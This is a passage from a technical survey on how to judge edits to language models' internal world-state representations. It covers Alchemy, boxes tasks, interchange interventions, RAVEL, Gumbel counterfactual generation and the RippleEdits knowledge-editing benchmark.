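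An instruction that is allowed after the first text but not after the second uses beaker 2 as if it still had liquid in it. The edit reduced the share of these instructions from 75.8% (96.2 minus 20.4) to 29.0% for BART and from 55.1% to 11.4% for T5. The models therefore stopped using beaker 2 in most of the cases where they would otherwise have used it, but more than a quarter of BART's instructions still used it.

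The same method shows a side effect of the edit. Beaker 1 should have stayed empty, but the share of instructions that used it rose from 1.2% to 7.1% for BART and from 2.9% to 9.1% for T5. One possible reason is that the copied activations came from a text in which beaker 1 was still full, and they still encoded some of that information.

Even with these figures, we can't tell whether the model represents beaker 2 as empty or has only become less likely to mention it, because not using an empty beaker is the correct behavior. The opposite edit, filling beaker 2 when it is empty in the text, would be more informative. The model would then have to start writing instructions that were impossible before, which it could not do just by mentioning beaker 2 less.

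Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, raise a related objection to the experiment. The copied activations always came from a text with an instruction to drain the beaker completely. The word "drain" alone indicates that the beaker is empty, whatever it held before. The experiment therefore shows that this word changed the activations for the beaker's description, but not that those activations contain the beaker's full state. To test the stronger claim, a researcher could copy the activations for a beaker whose contents had gone from four units to two. "Drain 3" would then be forbidden and "drain 2" allowed, so the model would need to represent the amount.

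Kim and Schuster also reanalyzed the probing results for Alchemy, in which a probe on T5 had correctly identified the final contents of about 75% of beakers. In 87.6% of cases the beaker had either stayed the same or ended up empty. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases but in only 3.1% of the rest. This is further reason to doubt that the copied activations held much information beyond whether a beaker was empty.

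### What automatic checking cost

People wrote the original Alchemy instructions in their own words, which made it hard to check by program which ones were allowed. For the edit, Li, Nye and Andreas therefore switched to synthetic text, in which every instruction follows a fixed template, and a model they had fine-tuned on that text. The percentages above may not hold for models trained on the human instructions.

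The change seems to have made the task considerably easier. A probe on BART correctly identified 75.0% of individual beakers in the human-written texts and 88.2% in the synthetic ones. It identified all seven beakers correctly in about 8% of the human-written texts and 35.9% of the synthetic ones. These probing results suggest that the same edit would have had less information to copy with human-written text, but they do not show how well it would have worked.

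A judge should also check that the unedited model uses the state at all. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested this with 100 Alchemy inputs for which the exact set of valid next sentences was known. BART, trained on the instructions alone, ranked 100 candidate sentences, and its first choice was valid 48% of the time, no better than chance (about 45.6%). Versions that also saw descriptions of the true state during training reached 70% and 74%. If a researcher edited the first model and its output remained wrong, that would be weak evidence about whether the edit worked, because the model barely used the state.

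### Labels from a text adventure

Richer worlds have more facts to check. TextWorld generates text adventure games, in which a player explores rooms and types commands such as "open door" or "take key." Its engine has a list of possible facts, including properties ("the chest is open") and relations ("the key is in the chest"). After every command, it updates the set of true facts, and all others on the list are false. A researcher could change the engine's state to match an edit and get new labels for every fact on the list. Text games can also list the commands allowed at each point, as the player instructions in *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) mention, and a researcher could use this like a list of legal moves.

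The engine's state, however, includes facts that a reader doesn't know. A player who has seen only the bedroom can't be sure what is in the kitchen. Li, Nye and Andreas label such facts unknown, much like the open questions in an edit's specification. They rejected a simple rule under which players know only about objects they have seen or affected, because someone who has played many of these games may correctly guess what an unvisited room contains.

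Instead, they trained a separate BART model to read a transcript and list the true and false facts. They labeled a fact known if this model was confident about it and unknown otherwise. The unknown labels are therefore estimates from another model and less reliable than the engine's record of what is true. They would also be hard to obtain for an edited state, because the labeling model needs a transcript and no transcript describes the edit.

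Many of TextWorld's facts are also poor tests of an edit. Kim and Schuster point out that some are true in every game, such as the chest of drawers being in the bedroom. A method that ignores the text and always gives the most common answer is right 88.5% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the probe. An edited model could likewise get such facts right by relying on what is usually true across games, even if the edit had damaged its representation of the current game. To check that an edit left other facts intact, a judge should choose facts that vary from game to game.

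Li, Nye and Andreas edited activations only in Alchemy. In TextWorld, they tested whether probes could find the facts, but not whether changing the activations would change the output.

### Making the model commit itself

A judge can keep a model from passing with text that fits both states by testing continuations that are possible in only one of them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters with a simplified version of Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full, and any column with space left is a legal move. If the columns are 1,000 rows tall, a model that ignores the game and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

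Two different positions may allow the same moves for some time, but if they are truly distinct, some sequence of moves is legal from one and not from the other. Vafa and colleagues call the shortest such sequences the boundary between the two positions, and measure how many of them the model recognizes. The random model scores zero because it treats every position alike.

They compare different texts, but a judge can apply the same idea to an edit. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are possible in the edited state and impossible in the original one. The score is then

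recall = (continuations in B that the model accepts with the edit and rejects without it) / (all continuations in B)

The judge should repeat the calculation in the other direction, for continuations that the edit makes impossible. "Accepts" needs a probability threshold, because language models give every sequence some probability. In Alchemy, a single instruction can distinguish the states. The judge would supply that instruction and compare its probability with and without the edit, instead of waiting to see what the model writes. In the story about Anna's passports, the shortest continuation that distinguishes the states might be several sentences long.

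*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) edits the position of a taxi in a model that predicts routes one move at a time. In each test, the taxi's true intersection and its new one are both a single move from the same destination, but they require different moves. The edit subtracts the direction for the true position from the model's activations and adds the direction for the new one. It succeeds only if the model's top prediction is a move that legally reaches the destination from the new position, so repeating the old answer or making some other legal move counts as a failure. The average probability of the correct move rose from 10.0% to 56.9%. The model predicts route tokens rather than English, but the same design would work for stories. A judge could write passages in which a character must immediately fetch an object whose original and edited locations require different actions.

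Another approach is to have the edited model write out the whole state. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) does this with unedited models in chess, and compares the move sequences that are legal from the model's board with those legal from the true board. A mistake therefore counts in proportion to how much it changes the legal continuations. The paper acknowledges that a model may track the state correctly and still fail because it formats the answer badly.

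### Boxes and pretrained models

Kim and Schuster built a world in which each question requires a definite answer. A program places objects in seven boxes and describes them, then adds up to twelve operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2." The text ends with "Box 1 contains," and the model has to list the contents. An answer is correct only if it lists exactly the objects in the box, in any order. Every operation that empties a box names the objects removed, so the model can't infer that a box is empty from a word like "drain."

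Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used these boxes to test edits to CodeLlama-13B, which they did not fine-tune for the task. They trained probes to detect whether an object was absent from a box, present in it or removed from it, and then erased the information the probes relied on from the activations of one word at one layer. When they erased the signal for "removed," the object should have reappeared in the model's answer. They scored whether the target object changed as intended and, separately, whether the model still listed the other objects in the box. The two scores help distinguish an edit that has no effect from one that damages facts that should stay the same.

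Erasing the "removed" signal at the word for the object worked, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. This suggested that the model suppresses the word "jar" everywhere instead of representing that the jar is no longer in Box 2. The original test could not reveal this shortcut because each object appears only once in the world, so a jar that is not in Box 2 is not in any box.

Tang and colleagues therefore wrote texts in which the two possibilities lead to different answers. In one type, the hat is in Box 3, and the text instructs someone to remove the hat from Box 0. The model then has to list the contents of Box 3. The hat should still be there, but CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out 84% of the time, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time. In another type, two boxes each contain a pill and one pill is removed. The models wrongly omitted the other pill in 56% and 27%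 of cases, respectively. Erasing the "removed" signal at the best layer corrected between 59% and 74% of these errors. An edit can therefore match an exact answer key for the wrong reason if no test case distinguishes the intended change from a simpler one. A judge should look for the simplest change that would produce the same answers and add cases where that change would produce different ones.

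Their probes also suggest that the models do not keep a record of the whole world. At the last word of the text, a probe identified which of the mentioned objects were in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy. Probes for the location of every object, regardless of which box was being asked about, stayed below 30%. The models seem to gather the relevant facts only after the text specifies which box to describe. An edit made earlier in the text may therefore have no state to change, and a low score would then reflect how the model works rather than a badly aimed edit.

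Other experiments edit the model only toward states it has already read about. In *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025), a program writes two versions of a text about boxes that differ in one placement or move. The researchers copy activations from the model's run on the first version into its run on the second and measure how far this restores the first version's answer. The simulator supplies that answer too. This is an easier test than the mixed state in Alchemy, which the model had not read about.

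### Permitted, likely and natural

A simulator can show that an edited model contradicts the new state, for instance when the model describes draining a beaker that is already empty. It usually can't show which of the permitted sentences should be more likely. After the edit to the brass key, the player might unlock the garden door, look at the lantern, or open and close the chest repeatedly. A list of permitted actions treats these as equally good, so a model whose output no longer followed the story could still get a high score if its sentences stayed within the rules.

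Judges can recover some of this information if they control how the text is generated. They could build a synthetic version of Alchemy that chooses each instruction at random from those allowed, as in the random Othello games. The new state would then determine the ideal predicted probabilities after an edit. But these probabilities would describe the program that generated the text, not what a person would write about the same beakers.

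Games with payoffs can also provide a more specific target than a set of legal actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) edits a language model's internal beliefs about its opponent's strategy and compares the model's new strategy with a target for that belief. In repeated games with simple payoffs, the edit moved the model's strategy closer to the target in about 70% of trials. This is a weak standard, because a strategy can move closer to the target and still be far from it. In The Chameleon, a game about guessing a secret word, the edits did no better than chance. The paper attributes this to how the researchers constructed the edits for that game, using the model's word representations instead of a trained probe.

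The language of these worlds is also very simple. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) argues that tasks such as the boxes task are closer to solving a puzzle or running a program than to understanding a story. In the boxes task, each relevant change gets its own sentence and every object keeps the same name. A writer of ordinary prose might say only that Anna's brother came back for the passports, and leave the reader to infer that he opened the suitcase. Someone would have to decide what that sentence implies and translate it into the simulator's list of actions before the simulator could check it.

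## Using the model's response to a changed text as the standard

A language model takes ordinary prose as input, so a judge can use the unedited model's output on a rewritten text as the standard. The judge rewrites the original text to describe the situation the edit is meant to represent, then runs the unedited model on it. The judge then checks whether the edited model gives the same output on the original text.

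For Anna's luggage, the rewritten text might be "Anna packed the passports and the medicines in the red suitcase. Her brother carried it out to the car." The judge could add "To find her passport, Anna opened the" to both texts and compare the probabilities of the next word. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Run | "red" | "blue" | Any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, no edit | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
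| Original text, edited | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Rewritten text, no edit | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

A simple way to compare two rows is to add up the absolute differences between them. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) uses a sum of this kind to measure how much a concept affects a text classifier. Here the unedited model differs from the reference run by 1.4 and the edited model by 0.6, so the edit removed more than half of the difference.

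This standard doesn't require a list of possible states or permitted sentences. It also shows how likely each continuation should be, which a simulator usually can't. The judge can also put the new fact before the original text instead of changing that text, as the knowledge-editing benchmark *RippleEdits* does with prompts that begin "Imagine that."

### Copying one variable between two texts

In an interchange intervention, the second text supplies the edit as well. The researcher copies part of the model's activations from one text into its run on another, and predicts the result with a causal model, which here is a small program that describes the steps the language model might be following. The procedure is:

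1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Choose one variable in the causal model.
3. Run the causal model on the base input, but give that variable the value it has on the source input. The result is the predicted output.
4. Run the language model on the source input and record the activations that are supposed to carry the variable.
5. Run the language model on the base input, replace the corresponding activations with the recorded ones, and let it finish.
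6. Compare its output with the prediction.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs that pass:

accuracy = (input pairs on which the model gives the predicted output) / (all input pairs)

The mixed beaker representation in the Alchemy experiment came from copying of this kind, although there a simulator supplied the answers.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used the procedure to study how models track what characters in a story believe. In each story, two characters each fill a container, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. A simplified base input is "Bob fills the bottle with beer. Then Carla fills the cup with coffee. What does Carla believe the cup contains?" The source input reverses the order and changes the drinks: "Carla fills the cup with tea. Then Bob fills the bottle with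 water," followed by the same question. Without an edit, the answers are "coffee" and "tea."

Prakash and colleagues hypothesized that the language model first works out whether the right drink is the first or the second in the story, and only later retrieves the drink's name. Under their causal model, copying the name should change the answer to "tea," while copying the position should change it to "beer," because Carla's drink comes first in the source input and the first drink in the base input is beer. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying the activations at the last token after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs, while copying them between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer."

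Neither text leads to "beer" on its own, so a judge who compared the edited run only with the run on the source input would have marked this answer wrong. The answer is good evidence for the hypothesis because the edit could not have produced it by copying the source's answer. But the prediction is only as reliable as the causal model, so low accuracy may mean that the causal model is wrong or that the variable is somewhere else in the network.

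The model can also store the variable in more than one place. In another experiment, a character in the base story can't see what the other one does, so the right answer is "unknown," while in the source story the character can. Copying the activations for the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer at layers 10 to 23. Copying those for the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, only copying both together worked. Prakash and colleagues suggest that by this stage the model holds two copies of the information, which must match for the model to use it. An edit at a single position may therefore fail because another copy still reflects the old state.

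### Changing one attribute and sparing the others

Interchange intervention accuracy tests whether the intended variable changed. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also tests whether other attributes changed too. Its benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. Suppose a researcher has found a set of directions in the activations that seems to encode a city's continent. The base input is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source input is "Tokyo is a large city." Copying the source's values along those directions into the base run should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia." If the base input is instead "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French" after the same copying.

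RAVEL scores these two requirements separately and then averages them:

Cause = share of tests in which the target attribute takes the source's value

Iso = share of tests in which the other attributes keep the base's value

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding such directions in Llama2-7B. The best one, which they trained to satisfy both requirements at once, scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new prompts. Copying all the activations at the chosen position scored about 40%. Methods that did not use examples of the desired behavior to find their features did worst, scoring between 39.1% and 48.6%.

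These averages are easy to misread because an edit that did nothing would score about 50%. Huang and colleagues generally test a model on facts it already gets right, so such an edit would score close to 100% on Iso and close to 0% on Cause. An average of 48.6% could therefore come from an edit that half succeeds at both tasks or from one that barely changes the output, so a judge should report both scores. Copying more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

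Every supervised method had difficulty separating some attributes. Directions that changed a city's country also changed its language, and directions for latitude and longitude each changed the other attribute too. Huang and colleagues treat this as information about how the model organizes its knowledge, so a low Iso score does not necessarily mean that the editing method is bad.

RAVEL's definition of success also differs from the one needed for a world-state edit. The benchmark treats every attribute except the target as something to preserve, even though a city's country determines its continent. If an edit places Paris in Japan, the Iso score is higher when the model still places Paris in Europe. That is reasonable for testing whether two attributes have separate representations, but a judge who wants a consistent situation needs the continent to change too. The language is harder to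 classify. People in a Paris that had always been in Japan would presumably speak Japanese, while people in a Paris that moved there yesterday would still speak French.

### Where the reference text comes from

People can write reference texts by hand, as they did by rewriting reviews for *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for estimating how real-world concepts affect a language model's behavior. But Feder and colleagues point out that rewriting a large dataset by hand is slow and expensive, and that some properties, such as the writing style of a doctor's notes, are hard to change in isolation.

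Feder and colleagues use a news commentary about Donald Trump's State of the Union address to show why a reference text can be hard to write. To make the article about a different politician, a writer would have to change much more than the name, because the choice of politician affects the topics, the other people in the article and the adjectives. Even with Trump's name deleted, a classifier could probably still identify him. Feder and colleagues therefore changed the model's representation of the text instead of the text itself. This makes the standard difficult to apply, because researchers have the most reason to edit activations when a reference text is hardest to write.

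Rules can easily produce reference texts if a fixed list of words expresses the property. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) changed the gender of people in short biographies and created the references by substituting words, such as "she" for "he". The edits were made to an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes a whole text, and a separate model then turned the edited embedding back into words. BLEU, a standard score out of 100, measured how many short word sequences the result shared with the reference.

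| Embedding | BLEU against the reference | Gendered words that match the new gender |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the reference text, no edit | 78.68 | 98% |
| Edited by adding the average difference between the genders | 61.00 | 46% |
| Edited by linear optimal transport | 60.45 | 65% |
| Edited by MUtE | 32.93 | 85% |

Of the edits, the second row has the highest word overlap with the reference, although more than half of its gendered words are wrong. The reference differs from the original biography by only a few words, so a method that barely changes the text will match most of it. Saillenfest draws this conclusion too, and argues that MUtE's low overlap comes from a deeper change that preserves the core meaning. One example suggests that MUtE also introduces errors. The original biography mentions a bachelor's degree from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University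 of South Carolina. After the MUtE edit, Mercyhurst College is in South Carolina and the doctorate comes from an "Eric University" in Pennsylvania. A judge can avoid both problems by scoring the words that should change separately from the facts that should stay. The first row, which has no edit, shows how much overlap is lost in the conversion back into words alone.

If no one can write a matching text, the judge can look for existing texts that have the property. Niimi (2026), in *The Mouth Is Not the Brain*, built a small, separate model of the smartphone market that represents a phone's brand, its price and the customer's rating, and used it to guide GPT-2 in writing product reviews. The edits changed the market model but not GPT-2. Across 500 cases, changing the rating from five stars to one lowered the average sentiment of the reviews from 0.845 to −0.005, while changing the price or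 the brand had almost no effect.

Niimi then compared the edited reviews with 500 naturally occurring one-star reviews. Scores for the natural reviews clustered around both +0.75 and −0.75, perhaps because disappointed customers also describe what they had hoped for, and the edited reviews had a similar distribution. This comparison is more demanding than checking that the average fell, because an edit that made every review equally hostile would lower the average without reproducing the distribution. But Niimi reports no statistical test of the match, and a comparison between groups can't assess individual reviews, so it would miss one that had the right tone but complained about the wrong phone.

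Natural texts with the property also tend to describe its usual causes. One-star reviews, for example, often mention a broken phone or bad service, because those are common reasons for giving one star. Such reviews are a suitable reference under the belief revision reading, in which the new rating is evidence about what happened. Under the intervention reading, the phone should work as well as it did before the edit, and few real one-star reviews describe such a phone.

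### Replaying the same random choices

Language models usually write by choosing each word at random according to its probability, so the same model can produce different sentences from one prompt. A judge who compares a sentence from before an edit with one from after it therefore can't tell which differences are due to chance. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, solve this with an algorithm that takes a sentence from the original model, finds random numbers that could have produced it, and reuses them in the edited model. The new sentence estimates what the original sentence would have been if the edit had already been in place.

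The method depends on a particular way of choosing a word at random. The model gives each possible next word a score, and the probabilities are calculated from these scores. The algorithm adds a separate random number to each score, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the word with the highest total:

next word = the word w with the largest value of score(w) + noise(w)

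With this distribution, each word is chosen with exactly its own probability. All the randomness is now in the noise, so the same noise and the same scores always give the same sentence.

Suppose a model can continue "Anna opened the" with only three words, "blue," "red" and "old." Their scores are 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model wrote "blue," and the judge wants to know what it would have written if an edit had changed the scores to 1, 2 and 0.

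The noise that produced "blue" is unknown, but "blue" must have had the highest total. The algorithm first draws the total for "blue", for example 3.0, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln(e² + e¹ + e⁰), or about 2.41. It then draws totals for the other two words, for example 1.5 and 0.8, from Gumbel distributions shifted by their own scores and restricted to values no higher than 3.0. It subtracts each word's score from its total to get the noise, then adds that noise to the word's edited score.

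| Word | Original score | Noise | Original total | Edited score | Edited total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 1.0 | **3.0** | 1 | 2.0 |
| red | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | **2.5** |
| old | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The edited model writes "red." It then scores the possible next words with "red" included in the text, adds the noise from the same position in the original sentence, and repeats these steps until the sentence ends.

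But more than one set of noise could have led to "blue." If the original total for "red" had been 0.6 instead of 1.5, its noise would have been −0.4 and its edited total 1.6, so the edited model would have written "blue" again. The same sentence and edit can therefore have several counterfactuals, and a judge should draw the noise many times before concluding anything about a single sentence.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects. They gave the original models the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, let them write up to 25 more tokens, and generated the counterfactual for each. The sentences were unrelated to the edits, so an ideal edit would have left nearly all of them unchanged. The most precise method was MEMIT, a knowledge-editing technique that changes a small part of a model's weights. They used it to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome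 instead of Paris and, in a separate edit, koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. It still changed the sentences by about 10–15%, measured by how much of one text would have to change to produce the other. The other methods, which included steering the activations toward honesty or a different gender, altered unrelated sentences more.

This measure detects differences in wording, not errors. Changing one word early in a sentence can change the rest of it, so a large difference in text may involve only a few changed facts. Some replacements were also as accurate as the original text. For example, after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, a sentence about a moth species contained different facts, but both versions were correct.

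Ravfogel and colleagues collected 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. Of the counterfactuals, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. The second figure probably overstates how often the edited model would write "Paris" in a fresh sentence, because the counterfactuals reused noise that had already favored that word. But it shows that the edit often failed to change the city.

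The successful counterfactuals also changed other details. In one, a museum established by Bernard le Gendre in Paris in 1308 became one established by Pope Hadrian in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that an ideal edit would change only the Louvre's location, so they treat the new founder as either a side effect or a spurious association in the model. The belief revision reading could justify the new founder, since a pope is more likely than le Gendre to have founded a museum in medieval Rome. The method reveals every difference between the two sentences, but not which differences the edit should have produced.

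The method also assumes a particular way of choosing words at random, which no data can confirm. Other ways give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, just as ordinary records could not distinguish the outcomes U and 1 − U. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel version because it is simple and has a long history in research on how people make choices.

### Agreement with the model and agreement with the world

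Running a model on a rewritten text shows how it responds to the new situation, which may not be how it should respond. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B usually omitted the hat from Box 3's contents after reading an instruction to remove a hat from Box 0. If a text with that instruction were the reference for judging a state edit, the reference run would probably omit the hat too. An edited run with the same mistake would then pass, and one that correctly included the hat would fail.

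Prakash and colleagues avoid this by using only stories that the model answers correctly, and RAVEL generally applies the same filter. On those inputs, the model's unedited answers are also the true ones. But the filter requires someone to know the true answers, and it removes the cases that the model gets wrong, so the resulting accuracy applies only to situations that the model handles correctly without an edit.

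Whether a shared error matters depends on the purpose of the edit. A researcher who wants to know whether certain activations represent the location of the hat should compare the edited model with the same model's response to the changed text, including its mistakes. If both runs make the same mistake, that is evidence that the edit changed the representation the model normally uses. This agreement doesn't help someone who edits a model to make its output correct.

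Rewriting can also change more than the target fact. The rewritten passage about Anna no longer mentions a blue suitcase, which is partly why the reference run gave "blue" a probability of zero. The edited model still read about a blue suitcase, which Anna might open for something else. Some of the remaining difference of 0.6 therefore came from the judge's rewrite. Adding a sentence such as "Then Anna moved the passports to the red suitcase" would keep the blue one, but it would also imply that Anna opened both suitcases and knows where the passports are. As with the wet street, the model may also infer a cause for the new fact, so using a reference text usually means adopting the belief revision reading unless the judge explicitly rules out the likely causes. Writing several versions of the reference text helps, because an answer that changes with the wording can't be a firm requirement.

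A rewritten text also affects the model at every layer and every later position, whereas most edits change activations in a few places. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that changing the text had a much larger effect than editing activations when gpt-oss-20b chose moves in a small grid world described in text. When they combined the prompt from one decision with written reasoning from another, the model gave the move that matched the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 60–67%, compared with 13–17% for its original move for that prompt. They then edited activations at up to 12 tokens near the end of the reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Even replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision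 redirected only 20.8% of choices at the best layer.

These edits targeted the choice of a move rather than the state of the grid, but a judge can use the same check for a state edit. If copying every activation at a site from the reference run does not reproduce the reference answer, copying only part of them is unlikely to. The site may contain too little of the relevant information.

Some edited states have no natural wording. The brass key specification puts the key in the player's pocket although no one has taken it out of the chest. A text that states this outright reads like the start of a ghost story, and the model may well continue it as one. In Othello, the equivalent of a reference text is a list of moves that leads to the altered board. Unreachable boards have no such list, so the correct next moves could only come from the rules of the game.

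## Deriving consequence questions from a knowledge graph

A judge can work out what follows from an edit, even when no text describes the edited situation, by using rules for how one fact depends on another. Researchers in knowledge editing write test questions this way. Because they edit facts about the real world, they can use a knowledge graph, a database of how people, places and things are related. A short story has no such database, but many of the questions have equivalents there.

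### The edited fact and its neighbors

The simplest tests need no rules. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine." (He was a physicist.) After each edit, they compare the probabilities of the new answer and the old one:

edited fact and its paraphrases: P(new answer) > P(old answer)

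neighboring subjects: P(old answer) > P(new answer)

A neighboring subject is one for which the old answer is true and should stay true. For the edit to Curie, another physicist such as Robert Millikan would be a neighbor. Each record has two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbors.

The neighbors matter because an edit can pass the other tests by changing everything at once. After Meng and colleagues used ordinary training to teach GPT-2 XL each new fact, it preferred the new answer in every case, but it preferred the old answer for only 40.4% of neighbors, down from 78.1% before the edit. An older dataset, zsRE, tests a fact chosen without regard to the edit, and there the same kind of training barely lowered accuracy, from 24.2% to 23.2%. Meng and colleagues' own method, ROME, which changes the weights of a single layer, scored 100% on the edited facts, 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4%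 on neighbors.

Comparing the probabilities of the old and new answers is a lenient test, because a third answer may be more likely than either. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) also checked whether the model would write the right answer. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA3 with the AlphaEdit method, the old answer was more probable than the new one for 72.7% of neighbors, but the model produced the old answer for only 31.0%.

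CounterFact also includes a check on longer text. The edited model writes a passage about the subject, and a program compares the passage's vocabulary with that of reference texts about other subjects that have the new property. For Curie, these would be texts about people who work in medicine. After the ROME edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie "was known for inventing the first vaccine." A medical word like "vaccine" probably raises the similarity score, although nothing in the edit implies that Curie invented one. The check can detect that the topic has changed, but it doesn't test whether the new statements follow from the edit.

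None of these tests covers the consequences of an edit. Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits a fact in only one direction. A model that learns "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" needs a separate edit for "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle." A model could pass every check on the first sentence and still get the second one wrong.

### Rules for what must change

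In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduce the RippleEdits benchmark to test such consequences, which they call ripple effects. They write each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Prince, Sibling, Tyka Nelson). An edit replaces the object or, if the relation allows several, adds another. Their main example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table applies their six criteria to this edit.

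| Criterion | What it tests | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from a rule | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | The new fact combined with a fact about the new object | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | The new fact reached through another subject | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
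| Subject aliasing | Another name for the same subject | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Other objects of the same relation | Who is a sibling of Prince, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

To produce these questions automatically, Cohen and colleagues chose 54 relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. For each one, they wrote a sentence template and a list of the relations that depend on it. The list for Mother includes Sibling, Brother, Sister, Aunt and Uncle, because changing someone's mother may also change these relatives. A rule for each relation on the list determines the new answer. Relations not on the list provide the questions about unaffected facts, so wrongly listing a relation can mislabel a fact that should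 stay the same as one that should change.

It is hard to get the list right. In the illustration, Prince's mother must stay the same, but Cohen and colleagues also describe a rule that siblings have the same mother, which would change Prince's mother to Carminowe's. The rule could equally well change Carminowe's mother to Prince's. The two could also be half-siblings with different mothers, in which case neither mother would change.

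*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same problem with fathers. If A becomes B's sibling, A's father might have adopted B, or B's father might have adopted A. Both updates fit the rule, but they can't both be right. *ChainEdit* has a separate template for each, so that a user can choose between them. A judge with no reason to prefer one should treat the father's identity as an open question. If the edit specifies that A and B are full siblings, the judge can still require the model to give them the same father.

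A question can also have several true answers when a relation has several objects. After an edit gives Prince a new sibling, Tyka Nelson is still his sibling, so her profession would be a true answer to a question about the profession of Prince's sibling. But in the procedure as Cohen and colleagues describe it, the expected answer comes only from the new sibling. A judge can avoid this problem by asking whether a specific answer is true, or by accepting every sibling's profession and testing the new sibling's separately.

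Many of the edits are also so strange that their consequences are unclear. For two of the benchmark's three subsets, a program picks the new object from objects of the same relation, so an edit could make London the capital of France. London might then be a French city, or the French government might have moved to England. A rule about capitals can't determine which, so this is another case of the problem of many possible worlds.

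### What RippleEdits found

The benchmark's abstract gives its size as 5,000 edits, but the paper's table lists 4,000:

| Subset | Source of the edits | Edits | Questions per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | Facts newly added to Wikidata | 2,000 | 26.8 |
| Random | False versions of randomly chosen facts | 1,000 | 18.8 |
| Popular | False facts about subjects of widely read Wikipedia pages | 1,000 | 25.6 |

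Cohen and colleagues checked 200 questions by hand and found that 98.5% were grammatical and all made sense, meaning that the subject and object were of the right type. This criterion excludes a question such as "The capital of Hilary Clinton is." The check did not cover whether the expected answer followed from the edit.

They also scored only edits where the model gave the new fact when asked directly, and only questions it had answered correctly before the edit. The second condition extends to the facts needed for an inference. For example, if an edit gives someone a new mother, a question about the new siblings counts only if the model already knew who that woman's children were. Otherwise, a model could fail because it lacked background knowledge, even if the edit worked.

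Both conditions help explain why a model fails, but they make the scores harder to compare. Only 29% of the questions in the recent subset remained for GPT-2, while 94% of those in the popular subset remained for GPT-3. The scores also leave out edits that failed completely. If 60 of 100 edits succeed and the model then answers 70% of the consequence questions correctly, the reported score is 70%, but counting each failed edit as zero would lower it to 42%. A judge should report the success rate alongside the score.

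ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which change a model's weights, had average accuracies of 38% to 66%, depending on the model and subset. Accuracy varied widely between criteria. It was at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting, but ROME's accuracy on logical generalization in GPT-J was 53.8% for random subjects and only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that facts about popular subjects are harder to update because more of the model's knowledge is related to them.

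Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. The prompt was "Imagine that" followed by the new fact and the question. With LLaMA, accuracy averaged across the subsets was 29 percentage points higher than with ROME. GPT-3, whose weights the researchers could not edit, averaged 82.8%, 90.3% and 77.7% on the three subsets with this prompt. A prompt makes the new fact available at every layer, much as a rewritten text does. The wording also presents the fact as a supposition, which a change to the weights does not.

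Cohen and colleagues then sorted 200 failures for each combination of model and method. The table shows the results for LLaMA.

| Kind of failure | ROME | "Imagine that" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the old answer | 20.5% | 11% |
| The model declines to answer, for example by writing "unknown" | 45% | 71% |
| The model gives another wrong answer or unrelated text | 34.5% | 18% |

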